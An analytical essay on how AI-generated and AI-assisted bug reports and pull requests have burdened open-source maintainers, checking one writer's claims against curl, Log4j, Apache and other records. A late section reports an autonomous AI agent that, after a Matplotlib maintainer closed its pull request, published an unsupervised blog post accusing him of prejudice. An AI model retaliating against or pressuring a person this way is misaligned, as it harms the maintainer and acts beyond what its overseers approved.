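The best measurement of a signal failing in this way comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models became common, a proposal that fitted one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in price, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers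 had good reason to value well-fitted proposals, which reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models became common, employers valued a good fit much less, and it no longer predicted success.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and removed the written signal from it. Without it, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little other evidence of it. Maintainers may be better able to judge ability, since they can look at a stranger's earlier code. But the simulation covers only the damage from choosing the wrong people, not the time employers spend reading applications, and maintainers complain mainly about the time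 they spend reviewing contributions.

### Two formal models

The best-known economic model of AI and open source describes a different problem from the one in the essays. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people build software by having an AI agent pick and combine open-source packages. These users may never read a package's documentation, report a bug or learn who maintains it.

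In the model, developers bear the cost of building a program before they know how good it will be, and then decide whether to release it. Releasing it adds a fixed cost for documentation and upkeep. Each user who deals with the project directly brings the developer a return in the form of reputation, job offers or paid work. AI lowers the cost of building by making existing packages easier to use. But if a share v of users use the project through an AI agent, the developer's average return per user falls to 1 − v of what it was.

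Koren and colleagues work through a case where v is 70%. Building costs fall by about 12%, enough to offset an 11% fall in returns, but returns fall by 70%. With the same values, their formulas imply that developers release 70% fewer packages and that users are about 36% worse off, even though AI makes each package easier to use.

The collapse follows from the assumption that people who use a package through AI bring its developer nothing. Even under that assumption, developers would keep building as many programs as before if at least 84% of their income came from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company licences. Some of the inputs are also rough. The figure for how readily users switch between packages, for example, comes from a study of video games.

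The model has no review queue. It treats bug reports as welcome attention, and its maintainers suffer from getting too little of it. Koren and colleagues' main example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, whose creator said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% and revenue by close to 80% while the toolkit grew more popular. They also mention curl's slop reports, in connection with a prediction that people will create more poor projects that never find users, but the connection is loose because a false report to curl is not an unused project. A maintainer could well lose users who might have paid and also receive more generated reports from strangers, but the paper supports only the claim about lost users.

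*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) comes much closer to Seuros's argument, although it is about scientific journals. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope. Ambitious projects used to take too much effort for weaker researchers to imitate. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand ever broader work to distinguish stronger researchers from weaker ones, and broader work takes longer to review. Eventually no finite amount of reviewing time is enough to tell them apart. Past some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

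In Achim's model, reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect it to establish something valuable, and less when more of what they read is poor. Seuros assumes that review capacity is fixed, but in this model it can shrink. That seems plausible for open source too, where discouraged volunteers can stop reviewing.

However, the result depends on the editor being unable to observe quality directly. If they could, making production easier would never reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. So for open source, the practical question is how much effort a maintainer needs to tell good work from bad.

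### Whether checking can get cheaper too

Automatic testing is part of the answer for code. Stenberg wrote in January 2026 that AI-generated pull requests had not been a problem for curl, because nobody needs to look at one until it has passed about 200 CI jobs. For a change that fails, h is close to zero. Bug reports have no such automatic check, and a report of an imaginary bug looks like any other until somebody tries to reproduce it. Robles and German found several projects, including the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, that accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it but forbid AI-written bug reports.

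That difference has narrowed. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports now often come with a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be among the hardest things for a reporter to produce. A demonstration makes a report's quality much easier to observe. But the reports also run to hundreds of lines, and the team still has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability and how serious it is.

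So far, AI reviewers have done more to improve curl's code than to save its maintainers time. Stenberg finds that they often spot mistakes after human reviewers have no more objections, but that they are not good enough to replace human review. Sorting pull requests by expected review effort may save more time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 agentic pull requests and tried to predict which would take the most work, using simple features such as file types and the size of the change. The 20% that its model ranked highest included 69% of the high-effort pull requests. A maintainer could postpone or close the highest-ranked ones first, at the risk of losing some difficult but valuable changes.

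Projects can also spread the work over more people. Curl's decision to handle minor vulnerabilities in public lets outsiders do some of it, though Stenberg admits that this does not reduce the hours each report takes.

Curl's recovery from 5% to about 15% shows how quickly better AI models can raise p, but V has risen too. The sender's cost is low but not zero. When curl went several days without a report in April 2026, Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, wondered whether there was some truth in the jokes about AI tokens getting more expensive. The supply of flaws could be a more lasting limit. Stenberg repeats a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds programs random input. However, new code keeps adding flaws, and a shortage of real ones would not by itself stop people from sending duplicates and false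 alarms.

AI may also make outside pull requests less valuable to maintainers. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) observes that maintainers can use agents to produce more of the code themselves and so depend less on outsiders. A maintainer who can get the same change from an agent in ten minutes has little reason to spend an hour checking a stranger's version, even if it is correct. Projects might then stop accepting outside code even without a flood of bad submissions.

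## The curl record, 2019 to 2026

Curl is Seuros's main example of a project worn down by AI, and the best documented. Stenberg has published its figures for years in blog posts, weekly e-mails and talks, and the project makes most reports public once it has dealt with them. But nearly all the figures come from Stenberg, who was also handling much of the flood of reports. The figures fit Seuros's account fairly well up to January 2026, after which curl had a different kind of trouble.

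### The bounty and its decline

Curl launched its bug bounty in April 2019, after earlier attempts that Stenberg describes as half-baked. HackerOne hosted it for free, and a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards for many years. The team therefore saved little money by ending the programme, which it did to free up time.

In the early years, more than 15% of submissions described a real vulnerability. Stenberg says that this share began to decline in the second half of 2024 and that the decline accelerated badly in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. By February 2026 his estimate was a little worse. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he told FOSDEM that one report in six used to be real, and that it was now more like one in 20 or 30.

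AI slop on the scale of July 2025 cannot explain the whole fall. If a fifth of submissions were slop and the rest had kept the old rate of 15%, the overall rate would have been 12%. At that share, the reports that nobody recognised as slop must have got much worse too. Stenberg had noticed this "human slop" and presumed that AI had also misled many of its senders, but less visibly. In his slides from February 2026, he put the share of slop much higher, at 30 to 70%, and said the exact rate was hard to assess. Slop would have had to make up two-thirds of all submissions to bring the rate from 15% down to 5% on its own, so it could explain the whole fall only if its true share was near the top of that range.

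Stenberg also offered two explanations that do not involve AI, neither of which Seuros mentions. Researchers may have found the easy vulnerabilities in the first five years. Many reporters seemed to act in bad faith, arguing at length that their finding was critical but showing no interest in helping to fix it.

By December 2025, curl was receiving reports much faster than in the first half of the year, when it averaged about two a week. Stenberg's e-mails record six submissions on HackerOne in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, twelve in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* and nine in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. The team confirmed two of those 27 as real problems. One report that month was 736 lines long.

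On 14 January 2026 Stenberg opened a pull request to remove the bounty from curl's documentation, and journalists reported the news before the official announcement. The programme ended on 31 January. The project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting feature and promised to keep banning and publicly ridiculing people who sent slop. Stenberg admitted that the diagnosis might be wrong and that the reports might keep coming without the money.

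### An invented report

The invented HTTP/3 report of May 2025 shows why slop could take so long to dismiss. Its sender called the supposed flaw a "stream dependency cycle exploit" and included a fake debugging session that listed the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on.

A maintainer would normally take such a record seriously, because a person who could fake one convincingly could probably have found a real crash. Stenberg still uses what appears to be the same report in his talks. The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) list faults in nearly everything it contains, including the crash and the register contents. Searching curl's code for the function named in the report would have exposed it in seconds, because the function doesn't exist. But a maintainer who assumes that the sender has at least seen a crash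 will start by trying to understand the argument, and Stenberg blames inexperience with such reports for the time spent on this one.

Incorrect reports in 2026 are usually about code that exists. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanning service, three were not bugs, and Stenberg calls another completely wrong. Rejecting that report required someone to understand curl's code, which was already correct. The patch supplied with it would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

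### From slop to too many good reports

Submissions fell in February. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that it was too early to draw conclusions, and that slop had already turned up in the new inbox on GitHub. In March curl returned to HackerOne because GitHub's reporting feature had proved inadequate, but it did not bring back the rewards.

In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average and that the time of large amounts of slop was over. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published a few days later, reports that volume had doubled and that the confirmed rate had recovered to 15 to 16%, matching or slightly exceeding the 2024 level. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

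The confirmed rate understates the improvement, because more of the remaining reports now described real bugs. Stenberg later put their average share of all reports in 2026 at about 43%. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of reports described something that needed fixing, compared with about 35% in the bounty's first five and a half years. So the reports of 2026 were better than both the slop of 2025 and the reports curl received before AI tools were common.

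Report volume had already risen before the bounty ended, which makes the doubling less striking. A report every 20 hours is 8.4 a week, and curl received nine a week through HackerOne in those three weeks of December. By April, reports were arriving at about the same rate as in December, but roughly one in six was a real vulnerability, compared with two out of 27 in December. Three weeks is a small sample, and December may have been unusually busy.

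Good reports were harder on the team. In *The pressure*, a May 2026 post, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that handling them took up nearly every working day. Halfway through its release cycle, curl had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg, who had long worked 50-hour weeks, was now working more, and Stenberg's wife had voiced concern about it for the first time. The estimate in the October slides is hours to days of work per issue, with higher-quality reports taking longer.

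In June, the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen reported in *Curl tar sommarledigt mitt i apokalypsen* (2026) that curl was confirming a vulnerability every 59 hours. The team was receiving more than one report a day, so it would have been confirming about a third of them, twice the share in April. The share would be lower if some of the vulnerabilities came from scans that curl had arranged itself.

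Curl's July pause, announced in June in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), lasted until 3 August. The rules for bodies that assign CVE numbers require an answer within 72 hours in some critical cases. Curl took the risk that such a case would come up, and none did. Stenberg said afterwards that only one report had arrived by private e-mail, that the maintainers had felt relief within days, and that the month off was possibly their best decision in a long while. The team had expected a backlog in August, but *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2026* describes reports only trickling in.

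The calm ended in late October, when curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) says that this surge was the only reason for making less serious reports public. By November 21, the rate had dropped to eight a week (*[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*).

### The latest figures

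Stenberg has found reports harder to count since the October change, and *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* says only that curl keeps receiving quite a large number of them. Nineteen vulnerabilities were then awaiting publication, and Anthropic's scanner had just sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after the next release. Stenberg wrote in October that slop had been practically gone since the spring.

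None of the eight reports in the week to 21 November was a vulnerability, and only 11% of Anthropic's 45 findings were. But curl had by then raised the threshold for its lowest severity level, so a lower confirmed rate this autumn could reflect stricter judging as well as weaker reports.

The rate also depends heavily on who is reporting. In May, somebody with access to Anthropic's model Mythos scanned curl and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one. AISLE, a company that finds vulnerabilities with AI, says in a press release that it sent 29 findings in August and that 24 of them (83%) became CVEs (AISLE, 2026). Other AI systems had already searched the same code. A press release is not a neutral source, but Stenberg also praises AISLE's accuracy and attributes it partly to the skilled people behind the tool. If AISLE's staff discard weak findings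 before reporting, they are doing work that would otherwise fall to curl's maintainers.

By 17 November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, most of them after it stopped paying bounties. The bounty program had produced 87 in almost seven years. It therefore seems doubtful that researchers had exhausted the easy vulnerabilities by 2025, unless "easy" means easy to find without AI. Most of the new vulnerabilities are minor, though, and only one was rated HIGH, the first since October 2023.

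Curl's maintainers asked for part of this extra work. Stenberg requested AISLE's review in late August, and a maintainer enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanning service. The companies gain publicity in return. AISLE's chief scientist called the curl results a "stronger signal" than the 500 CVEs the company had found across all projects. Reputation can matter more to such a company than a few thousand dollars in rewards, so ending a bounty does little to discourage it.

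### How typical curl was

Seuros argues that AI slop is a general problem because projects with little in common complain about it. Stenberg's January post contains two pieces of evidence against this.

HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that ran public bounties on its platform. Over four quarters, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to the others, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Stenberg concluded that sloppy reports affected curl more than the average open-source project, and suspected that the money was largely why. But the other projects paid too, so money cannot explain why curl fared worse. Curl's fame may have attracted more people, though Stenberg leaves the question open.

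The comparison covers the number of reports, not their quality, so slop could have replaced good reports at Ruby or Node without changing the total. Quarterly figures could also hide a burst lasting a few days, and the comparison leaves out projects that pay nothing. Still, it counts against Seuros's economic argument. AI made reports to Ruby as easy to write as reports to curl, and Ruby also offered money for them, yet Ruby was not flooded. Reports being easy to write may be necessary for a flood, but it was evidently not sufficient in 2025.

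The good reports of 2026 seem to have been much more widespread. When Stenberg informally asked other maintainers in April, people from more than two dozen projects, including Ruby, said they saw the same trend. So the evidence that other projects share curl's experience is better for this later problem, which Seuros does not discuss, than for the one in the essay.

Curl had no such trouble with pull requests in January, which matters because Seuros uses curl to introduce an argument that is mostly about code. According to the October slides, there was still no flood of pull requests to match the flood of reports. But less than three weeks later, Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over the previous month or so. The quality was "not always top notch", and some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations, perhaps because they did not understand their own change.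 Curl responded by limiting every contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI.

This resembles the beginning of what Seuros describes, but Stenberg was mostly pleased by late November. Curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year, even though it limits how much one outsider can submit at once. Fourteen people had made ten or more changes, and five of those were newcomers. Stenberg was spending more time reviewing, but thought it worthwhile because the development team was growing. Many of the newcomers had help from AI, which Stenberg thinks gave them the confidence to take part. Publishing the minor vulnerabilities had also given them more to work on.

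### Checking the essay against Stenberg's account

Most of Seuros's claims about curl in *OpenSourceShit Part 1* have a basis in Stenberg's writing, but several details are outdated or overstated.

| Seuros on curl | Stenberg's account |
|---|---|
| The bounty ran for almost six years | It ran from April 2019 to January 2026, nearly seven years |
| It paid over $86,000 for 78 vulnerabilities | It paid over $100,000 for 87 |
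| About 20% of submissions were AI slop by mid-2025 | The same |
| The confirmed rate fell from over 15% to below 5% by late 2025 | The same fall, but the rate was already about 5% by early July 2025 |
| Seven reports arrived in sixteen hours and none were real | Some described true bugs, but none a vulnerability |
| The team has seven people | Stenberg's slides list seven members of the security team |
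| Removing the reward is "the whole strategy now" | Curl also banned senders, changed platform and later paused all reports |

Seuros's wrong totals are probably old ones. AISLE gives 81 vulnerabilities and over $90,000, which falls between Seuros's figures and Stenberg's. All three work out at about $1,100 per vulnerability, so they look like counts of the same programme at different times. "Almost six years" would have been correct in early 2025. *AI Slop Is DDoSing Open Source and Nobody's Stopping It* (2026), a blog post from February, had already used $86,000 and six years. The errors make the bounty look slightly less successful than it was, but the argument does not depend on them.

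The seven reports matter more. Stenberg's account of them comes from January 2026. "None were real" means the reports were made up, while "none was a vulnerability" means they could still describe real bugs. Curl could benefit from learning about the real bugs, even though their senders used the wrong channel and overstated their severity.

Seuros also writes that volume reached eight times the normal rate in one week, but doesn't say when. The figure is plausible, since the twelve reports in one December week were six times the average for early 2025.

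The most misleading part is Seuros's undated quotation from Stenberg, "We still have not seen a single valid security report done with AI help." The essay places it just before the end of the bounty, so a reader would assume that it described the situation in January 2026. The programmer Simon Willison recorded it on 6 May 2025, when Stenberg announced that reporters would have to disclose their use of AI.

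On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which hunts for vulnerabilities with an AI agent, reported a flaw that became CVE-2025-9086. Stenberg called this the first report that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem in curl accurately. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers, working mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath, sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. Later that month, Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported another real vulnerability. By mid-December, curl was preparing to publish three vulnerabilities, all found by AI-powered tools. Stenberg had been publicly acknowledging valid AI-assisted reports for about five months when the bounty closed.

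Seuros also leaves out everything after January. By the time the series was complete in early July, more than two months had passed since Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Curl had just closed its inbox for July because it was receiving too many good reports. Including this would have weakened Seuros's claim that the quality of contributions has collapsed, but strengthened the claim that maintainers cannot keep up, because accurate reports strained curl's team more than false ones had.

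### What ended the slop

The slop disappeared within about three months of the bounty's end, as one would expect from Seuros's economic argument. But curl also changed platforms twice in the same short period, and a new generation of AI tools arrived, so the timing doesn't show which of the three changes was responsible.

The platform is the easiest explanation to rule out. Curl used HackerOne in December, when most reports were bad, and again in April, when many were good. Stenberg also said HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the change, as Elektroniktidningen reported in *New problem*. The move to GitHub may still explain part of the dip in February, because some bounty hunters on HackerOne would no longer have come across curl.

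Stenberg credits the improvement mostly to better tools, and the timing supports this. Big Sleep, ZeroPath and AISLE were already producing good reports in the autumn of 2025, while the bounty was still running and curl was still receiving a lot of slop, so removing the reward cannot have caused that improvement. Ordinary reporters probably gained access to similar abilities after that. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that all modern AI models were good at finding security flaws, and that anyone with some time and curiosity could use them for it. Stenberg also said that countless other projects, many of them not on HackerOne, had seen the same change. Those projects would not all have changed their rewards at the same time as curl.

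Better tools explain the good reports more easily than the disappearance of the bad ones, though, because somebody can still ask a chatbot for a vulnerability and send the first answer without checking it. Perhaps that first answer is now usually good enough to make an acceptable report. Or perhaps the people who sent slop only wanted the money and left when the payments ended. Both could be true, and either would have produced the figures Stenberg published.

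Slop still arrived in February, after curl had stopped paying, which counts slightly against the second explanation, although some senders may not have heard that the payments had ended. Projects that kept their bounties would provide better evidence. If slop vanished there at the same time, the tools explain the change, but if it continued, the reward mattered. HackerOne's comparison cannot settle this because it ends before the change, and Stenberg's informal poll did not separate projects that paid from those that did not.

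## What other projects reported

In *OpenSourceShit Part 1*, Seuros lists five other cases to show that curl was not an exception: Jazzband, Godot, Node.js, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, and Open Collective. The people involved describe several different problems, some of which began long before AI tools were common, though Seuros sees the "same failure mode" in all of them.

### Jazzband and Godot

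Jazzband was a collective that looked after 84 Python projects over ten years. Anyone could join, and every member could change the projects' code and merge other people's pull requests.

Seuros writes that Jazzband "shut down entirely" and that its maintainer named AI-generated spam as a primary driver. Founder Jannis Leidel's closure notice from March (Jazzband, 2026) does list AI spam first. But the worry he states is about letting every member merge changes, not about the hours that reviewing takes. Jazzband had assumed that the worst a newcomer would do was merge the wrong change by accident, and Leidel no longer thought open membership was safe. Most projects never let strangers merge changes, so this reason for closing does not apply to them.

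Leidel gives no count of the spam Jazzband received. In the notice, Leidel mentions the share of reports to curl that were confirmed, GitHub's new option to turn off pull requests, and an unsourced figure that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests meets project standards.

Much of the notice is about older problems. Every project transfer and infrastructure decision went through Leidel, who admits to having become a single point of failure for 71 projects. Volunteers offered to help but didn't stay. People were asking whether Jazzband could last as early as 2017, and in 2021 Leidel presented a plan to add managers and bring in outside money, but almost none of it was carried out. Some projects had already left, several of them for Django Commons, a similar collective with five administrators. Leidel credits Django Commons with getting its governance right from the start. It presumably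 receives the same kind of spam, so having one overworked administrator may have hurt Jazzband at least as much as AI did.

The claim that Jazzband had "shut down entirely" was also premature in July. Under its *Wind-Down Plan* (2026), projects move to new homes between June and December 2026. Leidel is due to archive the organisation in early 2027, along with any project that nobody takes over.

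Godot's experience fits Seuros's argument much better. GamingOnLinux's *Godot Engine suffering from lots of AI slop code submissions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a game developer complained on Bluesky that the engine was getting more and more AI-written pull requests from people who did not understand their own changes. Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's maintainers, replied that these were "increasingly draining and demoralizing" and asked for money to pay more maintainers. PCGamesN's *A recent rise in "AI slop" code submissions is "draining and demoralizing"* quotes Verschelde as saying that the team had to second-guess every newcomer's pull request, several times a day.

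Kotaku connected the complaint with the more than 4,600 pull requests then open on Godot's GitHub page. Those requests had accumulated over years, and the total does not show how many involved AI. In a post about its contribution policy, Godot Engine (2026) attributes much of the backlog to a shortage of qualified reviewers, which the team had known about and "successfully ignored". It treats part of the backlog as a healthy sign that the team is careful about adding features. It says AI added to the problem, and its explanation is nearly the same as Seuros's: pull requests have become easier to make but not to review.

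The experience of Godot's maintainers also supports Robles and German's point about training newcomers. They find reviewing tedious but rewarding when it may produce a future reviewer. It is much harder to justify in their free time when their comments only end up in a language model. Godot has since announced a ban on most AI-written code. Its post mentions no resignations, so it doesn't support Seuros's remark that this kind of erosion empties teams "one resignation at a time", though that may be true of other projects.

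### Node.js, Larson and Open Collective

Seuros's other three cases are about security reports. Node.js has the best data of the three. It typically receives six or seven vulnerability reports a month, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up*. Between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026 it received over 30, compared with three in the same weeks a year earlier. HackerOne's comparison with curl had shown Node.js as roughly flat over a year, and the surge began near the end of that year.

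Node.js responded by requiring reporters to have a HackerOne Signal of at least 1.0, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Signal measures the quality of a person's past reports. At first, newcomers with no score could still send a few reports. Since 19 February, they have had to contact the security team through a chat service instead.

Seuros calls the reports "AI-slop". Node.js called them low-quality and wrote that the trend had been growing for years, but did not mention AI. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the OpenJS Foundation (2026) does blame AI for a surge in reports, and describes the 30 as invalid. But the same update summarises a February discussion, opened by Node.js's security lead, which suggests that "slop" is the wrong word for many of the recent reports. Most fell outside Node.js's threat model, the document that sets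 out which attacks the software is meant to resist, but described bugs worth fixing. Many were near-copies of one another, probably because the senders had used the same AI models. The security lead proposed handling all reports in public, since anyone with a capable model could find the same bugs. Curl made a narrower version of that change eight months later.

Node.js has also stopped paying bounties. The project attributes this to the end of its funding from the Internet Bug Bounty, which also paid curl's rewards, rather than to AI.

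Seuros dates Larson's account of slop reports to December 2025, but Larson (2024) published it, as *Slop security reports for open source*, on 3 December 2024, before most of curl's decline. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* relates that Larson, who sorts security reports for Python and other projects, had noticed an increase in reports that looked legitimate at first glance and so took time to refute. Larson gave no counts, and named careless people and faulty scanning tools as possible causes alongside language models. The correct date makes the problem older than Seuros suggests, but it also means the account doesn't belong in the list that Seuros introduces as "the shape of the year".

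In a later post, *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, Larson wrote of hearing from several maintainers that vulnerability reports are now often as long as a blog post, with more than five headings, and that it takes longer to judge whether the vulnerability is real.

The evidence from Open Collective, a platform that non-profit groups use, is a single remark. In May 2025 a security researcher posted on Mastodon about a fake report to curl, and Benjamin Piouffle of Open Collective replied that its inbox was also "flooded with AI garbage". *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* quotes the reply. Seuros attributes it to "engineers", in the plural. Piouffle gave no figures, so the remark doesn't show how many such messages Open Collective received.

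### Log4j, RubyGems and Google

Some cases that Seuros leaves out are better documented. One is Apache Log4j, a Java logging library in which a severe flaw caused worldwide alarm in December 2021. It has a bug bounty on the platform YesWeHack. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, Log4j maintainer Piotr Karwasz (ppkarwasz) counted 32 reports in the 17 months from July 2024 to November 2025, then 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February. The rate had risen from about two a month to more than sixteen. YesWeHack's *Log4j bug bounty program* page showed 69 reports in early February, which matches his count through January, and listed rewards of up to €10,000.

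Karwasz judged that the recent reports were overwhelmingly AI-generated, and that perhaps one in twenty described a real problem, even a minor one. The project gives security reports priority over everything else, so the false ones displaced ordinary work, and activity on the public code slowed from December. Karwasz decided to spend no more than 20% of the time set aside for Log4j on these reports, and proposed letting the doubtful ones wait for weeks or months.

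Karwasz writes in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that the total has since reached 140 reports, which have led to 10 CVEs. Three of those came from the first 32 reports, so the next 108 produced seven, or about one in 15, although some reports may still have been waiting for a decision. Log4j has two active maintainers.

RubyGems, which distributes packages for Ruby, had similar problems over the winter. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the organisation behind it, told LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026) that reports had increased tenfold and that none had been valid for months. Checking them used to take about 15 minutes a week but could now take a full day.

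Google, which has far more staff than any of these projects, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions were increasing and most were invalid. By then, curl had offered no rewards and received almost no slop for months, so rewards probably still attract careless reports even though the tools have improved.

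Maintainers elsewhere reported that the slop had receded. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), said in an interview published by early April that "the world switched" about a month before, from obviously wrong AI reports to good ones. He thought this was true of all open-source projects, but six months later Google was still finding most automated submissions invalid. In July, a maintainer wrote more cautiously on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that slop was falling in projects that still accept AI-assisted reports. That maintainer was agreeing with Collin Funk, another maintainer, who complained that many AI-written reports are still too long and exaggerate how dangerous a bug is.

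### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes a different problem, which Matplotlib faced in February 2026. It began when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request offering a small speed improvement. The pull request addressed an issue marked "Good first issue", a label for easy tasks meant for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews Matplotlib's pull requests, closed it because the project did not accept submissions from AI agents.

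The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. It replied to the closure with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh, the maintainer, of prejudice. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes its response: "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection". The next day the agent posted an apology on GitHub, which Seuros doesn't mention, and promised to read projects' policies before contributing.

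Shambaugh considered the post an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting code, and published several articles about it. In one, part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* series, Shambaugh reported that a senior Ars Technica journalist had then used AI to fabricate quotes when covering the affair.

In mid-February the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the episode a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched it between several AI models. The aim was to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human intervention. The article also reports that, according to the operator, nobody had ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The operator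 apologised to Shambaugh.

Seuros writes that the agent acted "with nobody in the loop to stop it". This is right in the sense that no human approved the post, if the operator is telling the truth. But somebody set the agent's task, gave it accounts it could publish from, and chose not to supervise it. That person could have required approval for anything that named a real individual, or switched the agent off. The operator's story is hard to verify, and anyone who had ordered such a post would have good reason to deny it.

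Part 1 mentions Jazzband's closure, so Seuros finished it at least a month after the operator came forward, yet it omits this and still quotes Shambaugh's early description of an agent "of unknown ownership". The omission matters because in Part 4 Seuros counts this agent among the opponents with whom no project could negotiate, but a project can reach an operator who reads the news and apologises, at least after the fact.

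The incident provides little evidence about overload, since it began with a single pull request that Shambaugh could close, and the work and distress came afterwards. It does add a motive to those in the cost argument. The operator was running an experiment and wanted neither a bounty nor a better CV, so no change to Matplotlib's rewards would have discouraged it.

### How common the problem is

Accounts like these are good evidence that the harm happens, and they show how. Without Karwasz's post, an outsider could have seen from Log4j's public code only that its maintainers had gone quiet. The accounts also show that curl's trouble did not come from some peculiarity of curl, which is part of what Seuros set out to prove.

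The projects Seuros lists cannot show how common the trouble is, because Seuros chose them for having it. Suppose 10,000 projects are well known enough to attract strangers, and 1% of them are in serious difficulty. That would be 100 projects, far more than Seuros needed for a list. The list could look the same if half of the 10,000 were in difficulty. Seuros calls the variety of languages and governance models "the tell", but 100 struggling projects would also vary in those respects.

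Projects that are coping have little reason to announce it, and two maintainers of such projects are on record because journalists asked them. Mike McQuaid, who leads the package manager Homebrew, told ITPro in *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* that low-effort activity had increased there too, and that Homebrew spends little effort responding to it. Bots close issues automatically, and maintainers close others without review or reply. McQuaid thinks people overstate how many projects are winding down. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, told Axios that "we're all just praying that we don't become the next target". Axios reported in March that slop was mostly hitting the most popular projects, which are also the ones journalists write about.

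There is also bias toward underreporting. TechRadar's *Open source software users are being hit by AI-written junk bug reports* notes Larson's point that maintainers are discouraged from sharing such experiences, and since vulnerability reports are usually private, outsiders may never hear of them. Some maintainers may also give up without saying so publicly.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Leidel and Karwasz both cite curl, and Piouffle was answering a post about curl. Maintainers who have read about curl may be quicker to blame AI for a bad month. In *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Nesbitt keeps a timeline of such incidents that includes many of Seuros's examples. Nesbitt invites readers to send in more, so the timeline will keep growing whether or not the problem is spreading.

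A better test is to count reports across a large group of projects, chosen without regard to whether their maintainers complain. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security Team* (2026) minutes come close to this. The foundation hosts many projects, including Log4j, and its security team tells the board the number of vulnerability reports every month, whether busy or quiet.

| Month | All Apache projects | Logging projects, including Log4j |
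|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 66 | 6 |
| November 2025 | 85 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 98 | 17 |
| January 2026 | 160 | 19 |
| February 2026 | 200 | 19 |
| March 2026 | 386 | 40 |
| April 2026 | 515 | 2 |
| May 2026 | 739 | 11 |

October was a quiet month, but even compared with July 2025, which had 119 reports, the number had grown sixfold. In February, the security team said AI was the likely cause. The reports covered 42 projects in November and 112 in May. Seuros is therefore right that the increase was general, at least for vulnerability reports within this one foundation.

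Log4j's place in the table shows that a single case can mislead. In December the logging projects received about a sixth of all Apache's reports, and Karwasz's post publicized their trouble. By May their share was 1.5%, and the web server httpd, the workflow tool Airflow and the data format Iceberg each received about four times as many reports as the logging projects.

The counts include both valid and invalid reports. In May the security team noticed new reporters sending large batches in which most of the reports looked invalid, and began asking them to pick out a few of the most convincing first. But open cases with a CVE number also rose, from 74 at the start of January to 228 at the start of June, so many reports were real. Apache took on another part-time contractor in March to help, a small exception to Seuros's statement that review capacity "did not move at all". Open cases still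 almost quadrupled over the same five months, from 297 to 1,139.

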